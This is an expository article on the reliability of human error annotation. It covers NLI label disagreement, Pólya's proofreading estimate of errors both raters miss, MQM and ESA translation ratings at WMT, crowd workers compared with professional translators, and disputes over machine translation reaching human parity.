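A small panel can't reliably distinguish a mistake from an ambiguity. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new judgements for each of 3,113 sentence pairs on which only three of five earlier raters had agreed. In one pair, the first sentence describes someone gliding with a huge parachute and the second says the person is "falling to safety". In another, the first describes a woman wearing headphones and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the original raters had said that the second sentence follows in each case,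 and two had said "neither". With 100 raters, the parachute pair split 50 to 50. For the woman with headphones, 93 chose "neither", so the original majority was unrepresentative. The pairs came from two collections, and the new majority differed from the old one in 25% of the pairs from one and 32% of those from the other.

Even 100 judgements don't show why people differ, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes this criticism of researchers who record only the spread of answers. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the low-agreement pairs and explain each label in one sentence. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged which made sense. In one pair, the text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the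 annotators had to judge whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had answered that this follows, one that it contradicts the text, and two that it neither follows nor contradicts it. On review, the annotators who had chosen "follows" and "contradicts" both rejected their own explanations.

The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (15%) were later abandoned by everyone who had chosen them. Part of the disagreement was therefore error by the annotators' own standards. But the average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, and alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, so much of the disagreement remained. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but that step removes disagreement by design. The same procedure would work for Mara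 and Joel. If Joel accepts Mara's flag once he sees her reason, the wording was probably not ambiguous to him. The procedure can't uncover a change that neither of them mentioned.

These figures probably overstate how often a check for meaning changes runs into real ambiguity. Nie's and Weber-Genzel's teams chose pairs that people had already disagreed about. The task also leads raters to guess what is likely, and *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about how to read a sentence. Two people can understand "she is wearing headphones" the same way and still disagree about whether she is listening to music. That kind of disagreement would not stop them from agreeing that a translation has changed "may" to "will".

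Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used software to find words such as "not", "most" and "only" in the pairs that Nie and colleagues had collected. The presence of these words explained only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed, although they seem an obvious source of ambiguity. Choi did not study what happens when such words are swapped, and all the pairs came from the low-agreement set. Still, the result gives no support for assuming that when raters disagree about a change from "some" to "all", the text must be ambiguous.

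### Estimating what both raters missed

Two raters' flags can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. The mathematician George Pólya published the argument in the mid-1970s, for two proofreaders of the same text. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* recounts that demographers were already using the same method to estimate numbers of births and deaths.

Let the text contain e errors. Mara finds each one with probability p and Joel with probability q, and whether Mara finds an error makes no difference to Joel's chances. If Mara finds a errors, Joel finds b, and c of them are the same, then

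a ≈ pe, b ≈ qe, c ≈ pqe

Multiplying the first two gives ab ≈ pqe², and dividing by c leaves the total:

e ≈ ab/c

Together they have found a + b − c different errors, so the number that both missed is about

ab/c − (a + b − c) = (a − c)(b − c)/c

Joel's finds can be used to estimate Mara's hit rate. She found c of the b errors Joel found, so her hit rate is about c/b. Dividing her own total, a, by that rate gives an estimate of ab/c errors in all.

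In the table of 1,000 segments, Mara and Joel each flagged 50 (a and b), and 20 of these were flagged by both (c). If every flag marks a real error, the text contains about 50 × 50/20 = 125 errors. Mara and Joel found 80 of them, which leaves about 45 among the 920 segments that both passed. Each rater's hit rate is about 40%, close to their kappa of 0.37, because when flags are rare, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's flags that the other repeats, and Pólya used that share to estimate the hit rate.

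The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. If Mara and Joel had shared 15 flags instead of 20, the estimated number missed would rise from 45 to about 82. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero, and Cut the Knot mentions a variant with c + 1 in the denominator that avoids this. Klazar (2026) proves in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the estimate's relative error shrinks towards zero as the number of errors in the text grows. But the proven guarantee is very cautious. For two readers with hit rates of 40%, the text must contain about 73,000 errors before the theorem guarantees an estimate within 20% of the truth 95% of the time.

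A larger text doesn't help if the assumptions are wrong. The derivation assumes that every error is equally likely to be found, but some errors are much harder to notice than others. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that this assumption can make the conclusions of a related proofreading model extremely misleading. The table below shows how large the effect can be when some errors are easy to find and others are hard, and the two raters still work independently.

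| Errors | Number | Each rater's hit rate | Found by each | Found by both | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 60% | 30 | 18 | 8 |
| Hard | 200 | 10% | 20 | 2 | 162 |
| All | 250 | 20% | 50 | 20 | 170 |

Mara and Joel would produce the same counts as before, 50 flags each and 20 in common, and Pólya's formula would again give 125 errors with 45 missed. The text really contains 250, and they have missed 170. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy errors, which makes both raters look more thorough than they are. In general,

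ab/c ≈ e × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + cov(p, q))

where p̄ and q̄ are the raters' average hit rates and cov(p, q) is the covariance of their chances across errors. It is positive when errors that are hard for Mara are also hard for Joel, and the estimate is then too low. Subtle meaning changes probably fall into this category, given how much more often readers missed close changes than distant ones in the text-change experiments.

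If the raters look for different things, the covariance can be negative. For example, if Mara concentrates on numbers and Joel on names, they will find few of the same changes and the estimate will be too high.

False alarms also tend to raise the estimate. Suppose that 10 of Mara's 50 flags and 10 of Joel's are false alarms, all on different segments. Mara then has 40 real errors, Joel has 40, and they share 20, which gives an estimate of 80 errors with 20 missed, instead of 125 with 45 missed. This is a serious problem with human error marks, since fewer than half were judged correct in one re-check. False alarms that both raters share also add to c, the number of shared flags, and can lower the estimate.

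Someone should therefore check the flags before applying the formula. Even then, if both raters looked for the same kinds of error, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. An error that neither rater could have noticed adds nothing to a, b or c, so a text could contain hundreds of such errors without changing the estimate.

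## Marking errors by type: the evidence from translation

To estimate what two raters missed, researchers need each rater's list of errors in the same text. Translation research is the best source of such lists, mainly because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year and publishes its raters' judgements. In 2025, developers could enter systems for any of 30 language pairs, and people judged the output for half of them (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Raters usually follow one of two schemes, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) or the simpler Error Span Annotation (ESA).

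### Scoring a translation with MQM

An MQM rater reads a source text and its translation. For each error, the rater highlights the faulty words (the error span), picks a category from a fixed list, and labels the error major or minor. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) give typical definitions in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because the meaning has changed significantly. A minor error causes no loss of meaning, but readers would notice it. Each major error adds 5 points, each minor error 1 point and each punctuation error 0.1. The total is the score for the segment (the sentence or paragraph judged as one unit), and 0 is the best score.

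Suppose that a German report on the drilling site contains these two sentences:

> Einige Bohrlöcher haben keine Stahlauskleidung und können undicht werden. Der Betreiber muss jedes Bohrloch monatlich prüfen, außer denen, die vor 2010 versiegelt wurden.

A faithful translation would be "Some of the wells lack a steel liner and may leak. The operator must test each well monthly, except those sealed before 2010." A translation system produces this instead:

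> Some of the wells lack a steel liner, and will leak. The operator must make a test of each well monthly.

| Error span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| (exception missing) | Omission | Major | 5 |
| "make a test of" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| comma after "liner" | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 11.1 |

A rater who overlooked the first two errors would give the translation 1.1 points, a nearly perfect score. Someone who knows no German could spot the two errors this rater would mark.

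The severity levels don't suit subtle changes of meaning very well. Changing "may" to "will" loses meaning, so it is not minor by the definition above, but a rater might not consider it significant enough to be major. The two levels differ by 4 points. If the rater chooses "minor", the false certainty about leaks gets no larger a penalty than the clumsy "make a test of".

Error categories can also be hard to tell apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the core version of MQM has 36 subcategories and the full version about 200, some with overlapping definitions. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018) gives an example in which a system translated "websites provide" into Croatian as "website provide". This looks like a grammar error, but the guidelines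 class it as a mistranslation because the English source has a plural. A rater who looked only at the Croatian could mark the verb as ungrammatical and miss the change from plural to singular.

### How ESA differs

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) to be quicker than MQM and to work without specially trained raters. The rater highlights errors as major or minor but doesn't classify them by type, and uses a "missing" marker for omissions. The rater then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 on a slider, where 33 means that the translation preserves some of the meaning, 66 most of it, and 100 that the meaning and grammar are perfect.

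Before starting, ESA raters complete a tutorial with a German sentence about a dog that ran outside. They are taught to mark "stayed inside" as a major error and give the translation 20 points, but to mark "walked" instead of "ran" as a minor error and give it 80. They therefore learn to treat at least some subtle changes of meaning as minor.

Kocmi and colleagues let the rater choose the score because adding up points works badly for long texts. A text with two major errors loses 10 points, and two copies of the same text lose 20, although the quality is the same. One mistake can also lead to two marks, as when a wrong German verb requires a wrong auxiliary. The raters' scores mostly reflected major errors. The number of major errors in a segment correlated at −0.52 with its score, compared with −0.20 for minor errors. A subtle change that a rater marks as minor may therefore have little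 effect on the final score.

In 2025, WMT's raters typically used ESA to judge 18 systems per language pair (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025). For the next campaign, WMT (2026) adopted a version in which the rater sees several translations of the same document at once. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting collection, which holds 561,481 error marks on 102,060 items from 48 systems. Raters annotated only 19.2% of the entries more than once, so most of the collection has no second list of errors to compare with the first.

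### How often two rounds of marking agree

Almaghout and colleagues compared complete rounds of marking of the same translations, in which different raters handled each segment. They used three collections:

- WMT's 2023 data for English to German and Chinese to English, with three rounds of MQM. The raters were professional translators who regularly do this work, according to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025).
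- Long passages from web pages in 70 language pairs, with two rounds of MQM.
- WMT's 2025 data for 14 language pairs, marked with ESA.

They measured agreement with the F1 score. Suppose that one round contains a marks, the other contains b, and c of the marks match. The second round confirms a share c/a of the first round's marks, and the first confirms c/b of the second's. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, an average that stays closer to the smaller one:

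F1 = 2 / (a/c + b/c) = 2c / (a + b)

Mara and Joel each flagged 50 segments, and 20 of these were the same, so their F1 is 40/100 = 0.40. In the first row of the table below, two marks match if they overlap by at least one character. In the rows for severity and category, they must also have the same label.

| F1 between human rounds | WMT 2023 (MQM) | 70 language pairs (MQM) | WMT 2025 (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|
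| Overlapping spans | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | – |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Even under the loosest rule for matching marks, only about half of the marks in one WMT 2023 round matched a mark in another. Raters agreed more on major errors than on minor ones in both WMT collections, but they agreed more on minor errors in the 70 language pairs.

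Mistranslation and omission are the error types closest to subtle changes of meaning. Their F1 scores are higher than those for awkward style (0.19) and grammar (0.18) in the same WMT 2023 data, so raters agree somewhat more about meaning than about wording. The scores understate how often both raters noticed a problem, because if one rater calls a highlighted word a mistranslation and the other calls it awkward, F1 for mistranslation counts this as a disagreement.

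The lowest figure in the table is for segments without errors. In the WMT 2023 data, when raters in one round found no errors in a segment, raters in another round agreed only about 10% of the time. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that this is because the segments are long, averaging 144 words in the English source texts, so raters can easily disagree over small imperfections. WMT's 2025 raters agreed much more often about which segments had no errors.

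Agreement on scores was also low. Krippendorff's alpha fell below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, in nearly every language pair. One exception was English to Egyptian Arabic in 2025, where alpha was above 0.90. About 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and raters had instructions to give 0 to anything in the wrong variety. Raters agreed because the fault was obvious, so the high alpha is not evidence that they would agree about a changed word.

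Earlier work had found similar problems. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024) calculated segment-level agreement (kappa) for MQM marks on WMT's English–German translations, and found 0.208 for 2020 and 0.230 for 2021. After two rounds of training, their own raters reached between 0.234 and 0.544, depending on the language pair and subject.

Klubička and colleagues found that raters agreed less about errors in more fluent translations. Two raters marked 100 sentences from each of three English–Croatian systems. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 for the oldest type of system, 0.67 for an improved version and 0.51 for a neural network, which wrote the most fluent Croatian. The researchers suspect that errors in fluent text are harder to detect and more debatable. The neural system also omitted more words than the other two, and omissions were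 among the errors the raters agreed on least. The sample is small and the systems are old, but today's systems are even more fluent.

### Planted nonsense and repeated readings

Agreement between raters doesn't measure how many errors they catch, so Kocmi and colleagues planted some. They hired new raters to assess 207 segments from each of 13 sets of English–German translations from WMT 2023. Ten people with MQM experience used MQM, while two separate groups, eight bilinguals and ten translators, used ESA. In some segments, the researchers replaced part of the translation with random words. In their illustration, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each rater saw both the original translation and the damaged version within a batch of 100 segments.

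| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Rater marked the nonsense | 76% | 56% |
| Damaged version scored worse | 78% | 86% |

ESA raters evidently noticed some nonsense without marking it, since they could simply lower the score. But the 86% isn't a hit rate either, because ESA scores vary even when the same person judges the same translation twice. A rater who overlooked the nonsense might still give the damaged version a lower score about half the time. If h is the share that raters noticed, and noticing always lowered the score, then

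h + (1 − h)/2 = 0.86

which gives h = 0.72. This is a rough correction, but it puts the ESA raters close to the 76% of the MQM raters. MQM scores are often tied, so a lower score is less likely to be luck.

On these figures, raters missed about a quarter of the nonsense phrases planted as attention checks, although they had the source on screen. Haste probably explains many of the misses. A typical rater spent 49 seconds on a segment with MQM and 34 seconds with ESA. At this speed, raters would presumably miss changes from "may" to "will" more often than nonsense, because the sentence stays fluent and sensible, but the study did not test this.

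When the same people annotated the same documents again two months later, their new MQM marks overlapped with the old ones in only 29.3% of cases, and in 11.6% of cases the marks also had the same category and severity. Each person was compared with themselves, so disagreement between raters can't explain this. Some may have changed their standards, but a simpler explanation is that people notice an error on one reading and miss it on the next.

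The number of marks also depended heavily on who the raters were. WMT's MQM raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment in the same translations, while the new MQM raters marked 0.53, the first ESA group 0.45 and the second 1.00. The new MQM raters' marks covered only 32% of those made by WMT's raters.

Major errors made up about a third of the marks in every group, so WMT's raters marked about 1.1 major errors per segment and the new MQM raters about 0.17. Some of WMT's additional marks could be quibbles, but unless its raters had a much lower standard for what counts as major, the new raters missed most of the major errors.

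Popov and colleagues found a similar gap in English–Russian translations from WMT 2024, but this time WMT's raters marked far fewer errors. Thirteen professional translators rechecked the translations without time pressure. They took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters, and marked 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65. The WMT raters' marks covered 21% of the translators' marks.

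Only 1.56 of the translators' 4.66 marks per segment concerned meaning, and the rest concerned grammar, style and other matters of form. WMT's raters shared 21% of the translators' marks, or about 0.98 per segment. If all of those concerned meaning, WMT's raters found 63% of the meaning errors, which is the most they could have found. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the shared marks must concern form. This estimate assumes that the translators' marks were correct. The translators also used a different scheme, with five levels of severity, which may have encouraged them to mark more.

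Errors that raters miss can also distort the evaluation of programs that detect translation errors. WMT's 2026 task for such programs uses human marks as the answer key. If a program finds a real meaning change that the raters overlooked, its mark counts as a false alarm.

### How many errors both raters miss

Pólya's proofreading estimate infers one rater's hit rate from the share of a second rater's marked errors that the first rater also found. If two rounds contain the same number of marks, F1 equals that share, so the WMT 2023 figure of 0.51 would mean that each round found about 51% of the errors. The chance that both rounds missed a given error would then be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 24%. The same calculation gives 30% for WMT 2025 and 41% for the 70 language pairs.

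Besides Pólya's usual assumptions, this estimate requires that two marks match only when they concern the same error. The table shows how the true share changes when an assumption fails.

| What may really happen | True share missed by both |
|---|---|
| Some errors are hard for everyone to notice | More than a quarter |
| Raters mark sound text as wrong, each in different places | Less than a quarter |
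| Raters mark the same sound text as wrong | More than a quarter |
| Marks for different errors happen to overlap | More than a quarter |
| Raters mark the same error in different places | Less than a quarter |
| One round finds many more errors than the other | Less than a quarter |

The last row follows from how F1 averages the two hit rates. Rates of 40% and 70% also give an F1 of about 0.51, but two such raters would together miss only 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% of the errors.

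False alarms could change the estimate considerably. If 20% of the marks in each round were wrong and never matched, each round would have found 0.51/0.80 = 64% of the real errors, and the two rounds together would have missed 13%.

Hard errors could shift it further in the other direction. If each rater finds 60% of a text's 100 easy errors and 10% of its 130 hard ones, F1 is still about 0.51, but both raters miss the same 53% of all the errors.

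Popov and colleagues' data suggest that this happens in practice. Besides WMT's raters and the professional translators, they had a group of in-house raters, who marked 3.34 errors per segment. The translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters marked, but only 65% of those that the in-house raters marked. By Pólya's reasoning, both percentages estimate the translators' hit rate. The most likely reason they differ is that WMT's raters marked few errors, mostly obvious ones that the translators also found. False alarms by the in-house raters could also have contributed.

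The estimate that both raters miss a quarter of all errors is therefore very uncertain. The share is probably higher for subtle changes of meaning, because readers find these hard to notice.

### Rankings from many noisy judgements

Translation researchers can reasonably reply that WMT exists to rank systems, and a ranking doesn't depend on any single judgement being right. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, 13 sets of translations (12 from machines and one by humans) formed 78 pairs. The average ESA scores put 74 of these pairs (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's own MQM scores. For individual segments, the two sets of scores agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.23 (1 means two rankings match perfectly, and about 0 means they are unrelated).

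Averages can be reliable when single scores are not because random errors partly cancel out. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score English–Japanese translations from WMT 2025. When raters saw one translation at a time, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. If the errors follow a normal curve, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 points in each score. The standard error of the difference between two systems' averages, each based on n segments, is then

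18 × √(2/n)

With 100 segments, this is about 2.5 points. The best system in that experiment averaged 80.4 and the worst 58.0, so rater noise is very unlikely to have reversed their order. But the second-best system averaged 80.1, only 0.3 points behind the best, and each system would need nearly 29,000 segments for a gap that small to be twice its standard error.

Large differences are easy to establish. In the 2026 campaign, Kanojia and colleagues entered translations that software had selected from those of several models. On average, these scored as well as the strongest systems when the software chose a leading model's translation, but up to 17 ESA points lower when it did not.

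Raters can miss most errors without affecting the ranking of systems, provided they miss the same share for every system. If one system makes 10 errors and another makes 20, raters who catch 30% will count 3 and 6 on average. Klubička and colleagues' two raters ranked the three systems identically, although one counted 317, 276 and 178 errors and the other counted 264, 199 and 132.

The ranking can go wrong when systems make different kinds of error. Suppose the first system's 10 errors are garbled phrases and raters catch 80% of them, while the second system's 20 errors are subtle changes of meaning and raters catch 30%. The raters will count 8 errors in the first system and 6 in the second, so the system with twice as many errors will look better. Rating more segments won't correct this, and will only make the wrong result look more certain. Raters could therefore favor a fluent system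 that sometimes changes the meaning over a clumsier but more faithful one.

A similar problem may affect comparisons between good systems. In Popov and colleagues' English–Russian sample, the ESA scores from WMT's raters separated only the weakest of eight sets of translations from the rest, while the professional translators' scores separated the eight into seven groups. The translators' scores also moved the human translation from third to first and one company's system, Unbabel-Tower70B, from second to fourth. These changes in rank come partly from the scoring, because the translators rated accuracy and fluency separately and their ranking averages the two. The human translation came first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two machine systems.

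A reliable ranking also doesn't show how many errors a system makes. The groups in Kocmi and colleagues' study ranked the systems in much the same order, although one group counted several times as many errors as another. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found the same contrast between rankings and absolute scores in translated tests for language models. In one French test item, "wrong" in the moral sense had become "faux" ("false"). In a Danish question about braking, a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time. Language models marked the translation errors, which were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the tested models' accuracy. Removing the estimated effect of these errors raised the scores but mostly left the order of the models unchanged, presumably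 because all the models answered the same faulty questions.

Averages don't help someone who has to approve a single drug leaflet, because they need to know whether that particular translation kept an exception or dropped it. In the WMT 2023 data, a second round of marking seldom confirmed that a passage was free of errors.

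## Crowd workers compared with experts

Many of the raters in the WMT studies were professional translators, and they still missed a lot. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online without testing their professional skill, cost less and are easier to find. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had both groups rate the same translations.

"Experts, Errors, and Context" (Freitag et al., 2021) used WMT's 2020 test sets for English to German (1,418 segments) and Chinese to English (2,000 segments), with ten sets of translations for each. People had written three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machine translation systems, including the top performers, had produced the rest. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), and six others scored every segment from 0 (nonsense)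 to 6 (perfect). Crowd workers, 276 for German and 70 for English, used the same 0–6 scale. All these raters could see the source and the rest of the document. Three professionals rated each segment under each scheme, and one crowd worker scored it.

Freitag and colleagues used the MQM scores as their standard. Ten sets of translations form 45 pairs, and the published averages show how many of these pairs each group ranked in the same order as the MQM scores.

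| Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 (one tie) |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| WMT's original raters, 0–100 scale | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

WMT had no score for one of the human translations into English, which leaves 36 pairs. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so WMT's original ranking for Chinese to English was no better than chance.

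Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked one of the human translations into English seventh and gave first place to a system that both professional groups ranked seventh. Each segment received fewer ratings from crowd workers than from professionals, but averages over 2,000 segments are fairly stable, so this probably doesn't explain why the crowd workers saw no advantage in that human translation.

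In English to German, the crowd workers got the order mostly right but saw much smaller differences. They gave the best human translation an average of 5.31 and the best machine translation 5.11, while the professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.95. The two groups therefore differed mainly on the machine translation. The crowd workers seem to have overlooked or forgiven mistranslations, for which machine translations lost more than four times as many MQM points as human ones. Freitag and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues, which found that crowd workers accept subtle translation errors more readily than professionals do.

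Crowd workers also seem to prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. For one of the German sets, linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. The professionals, using MQM, gave this paraphrase fewer penalty points than any machine translation (1.41 per segment, against 2.02 for the best machine translation), but the crowd workers ranked it fifth and WMT's raters ranked it last. A rater who prefers literal translations could penalize a faithful rewording and accept a literal sentence with one wrong word.

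WMT's original results depend on more than the raters' skill. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers never saw the Chinese and instead compared each output with a human translation. For English to German, the raters were a mix of researchers and translators, but they did worse than the crowd workers who used the 0–6 scale. WMT had collected less than one rating for every two English-to-German segments and had different documents rated for different systems, so some systems may have had easier texts.

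Some automatic metrics (programs that score translations, usually by comparing them with a human translation) agreed with the professionals more closely than WMT's raters did. For the machine systems alone, the metrics' rankings had an average Kendall's tau with the MQM ranking of 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English. Calculated from the published averages, the tau for WMT's human scores was about 0.33 and 0.29. However, the metrics' averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16 when the researchers added human translations to the ranking, because the metrics did not rank these above the machine translations as the professionals had.

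The standard came from professionals, who may share tastes that have little to do with accuracy. MQM somewhat limits the effect of these tastes because raters must identify an error before deducting points. The two professional groups agreed much less about individual segments (a tau of about 0.5) than about the ranking.

### The dispute over human parity

Raters who miss errors can make a machine's translations look as good as a person's. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues announced that their system had reached "human parity", which they defined as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine's translations and those of human translations of the same test set. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time.

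Under this definition, a less sensitive test makes parity easier to reach. Suppose a machine's subtle errors should lower its score by 4 points out of 100. Raters who notice only half of those errors will record a gap of 2 points. If their scores are otherwise as noisy as those of raters who notice every error, researchers need four times as many ratings to establish that the gap is real, and with fewer they may well find parity.

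Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had eight professional translators rate the same translations. Each rater compared a human translation with a machine translation and chose the better one or called it a tie. Four also saw the Chinese source and judged which translation expressed its meaning better, while the other four saw only the English and judged which was better written. All of them judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

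| What the raters saw | Chose the human | Chose the machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 0.244 |
| Source, whole articles | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| No source, single sentences | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| No source, whole articles | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

The test in the first row is closest to the original and had the same result: replacing crowd workers with professional translators was not enough alone to show a difference in how well the translations conveyed the meaning. The same professionals did find a difference when they judged whole articles. In one article, the machine translated the name of an app as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places, while the human translator always wrote "WeChat Move the Car". A rater who sees only one sentence from the article has less reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

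A less expected result was that raters who saw the source judged the machine translations more favorably than those who didn't. Läubli and colleagues suggest that machine translations follow the Chinese more literally, which may have appealed to these raters, who were mostly native speakers of Chinese. The two groups also answered different questions and had only four members each, so the result doesn't justify hiding the source from raters, who need it to judge whether the better-written version is accurate.

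Toral and colleagues challenged the parity claim in the same year. According to Freitag and colleagues, Toral's team showed that professional translators could tell human from machine translations where crowd workers could not. Toral's team also examined the problem of test sets in which some "source" articles are themselves translations. For those articles, the supposed human translation is the original text, so comparing it with a machine's output is not a fair test of translation. Läubli and colleagues avoided this problem by using only articles first written in Chinese.

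More recent evidence suggests that showing raters the whole document doesn't help unless the task asks them to judge it as a whole. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), ten professional translators rated English–Korean translations with ESA. Some documents came from a single system and others combined segments from several, so names, terms and level of politeness could change between segments. The coherent documents averaged 86.1 points and the mixed ones 86.9, and raters marked 2.31 and 2.37 errors per segment, respectively. But when three raters saw a coherent and a mixed version of the same passage and were asked which read like the work of one translator, they picked the coherent one in 87.3% of trials.

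People could therefore perceive the inconsistency, but ESA raters score each segment and have no obvious place to record it. The raters also worked faster with a document on screen, at 61 seconds per segment compared with 76 for isolated segments. The mixed documents tested only consistency between segments, so context might still help ESA raters with other errors, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

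### Parity claims about current systems

Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2018, and expert raters no longer reliably rank human translations first. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that human translations came first in WMT's MQM evaluations for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. That year the human translation from Japanese to Chinese came second of 15, the one from English to Spanish came eighth of 15, and two into German came sixth and ninth of 19.

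Human translators did better in WMT's main evaluation of the same year, placing in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In the English–Korean study of mixed documents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation scored almost the same on coherent documents, at 92.0 and 91.8 points.

By the 2018 definition, the strongest systems have now reached parity or better on standard tests in several language pairs. But these tests compare systems with particular human translations, which may not be the best that people can produce. WMT's raters found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. The way people produce a translation may also matter. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language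 model judge gave an average rank of 1.3 to human translators who edited machine output and 13.3 to those who translated from scratch. This could reflect better work by the editors or, again, a preference for literal translations, and no human ratings were available to determine which.

More careful rating can also change the result. When Popov and colleagues rechecked English–Russian translations without hurrying, the human translation rose to first place overall, though not for accuracy.

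The human advantage is clearer on difficult texts. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 examples that most leading systems get wrong. In one, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", the systems translated "nurses" with a Czech word for female nurses. Each example comes with rules that name the likely mistakes. The researchers asked 22 people fluent in both languages to score translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

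| | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Difference | 4.4 | 22.7 |

Without the rules, the raters scored the two translations nearly equally. They may have overlooked the mistakes or thought them less serious than the contributors did. The 22.7 points also overstate the human advantage in ordinary work, because the researchers accepted only examples that most systems failed, and the person who wrote each rule also supplied the human translation. Still, the comparison shows that fluent bilinguals can score two translations similarly even when one contains a mistake they would penalize if someone pointed it out.

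### Crowd failures in summarization

Crowd workers can also do badly at checking summaries in their own language, which requires no translation skill. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. All were native English speakers from Britain or the United States, and at least 90% of their previous work had been approved. The researchers ran three pilot studies to improve the instructions and paid £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for workers who passed two attention checks.

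Only 24% of the crowd workers passed both checks, which were meant to be easy. In one, a highlight described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. If the two checks were equally hard and every worker had the same chance of catching each one, that chance was about √0.24, or 49%. If some workers were careful and others paid no attention, the average chance was lower, but at least 24%.

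The workers also marked many things that were not errors. Experts from the hotel-search company trivago reviewed 60 of the marks and found no error in 32. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported, even though the instructions suggested searching for it with Ctrl+F.

The workers missed obvious errors and also marked correct text as wrong, which suggests low sensitivity and not just caution about reporting errors. The study can't show how much better experts would have done, because its experts reviewed the workers' marks instead of marking the highlights from scratch. The highlights were also an unusual kind of text, because they are deliberately flattering and workers had to accept phrases such as "a local gem" that the description didn't support.

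A larger share of crowd workers passed screening in an earlier test with hotel highlights. Thirty workers judged each item, but they only had to say which type of error it contained, if any. The researchers removed those who failed a single, very obvious check, which left 19 to 22 of the 30, or roughly two-thirds. The easier task may explain some of the difference, but the later test's second check also gave each worker another chance to fail.

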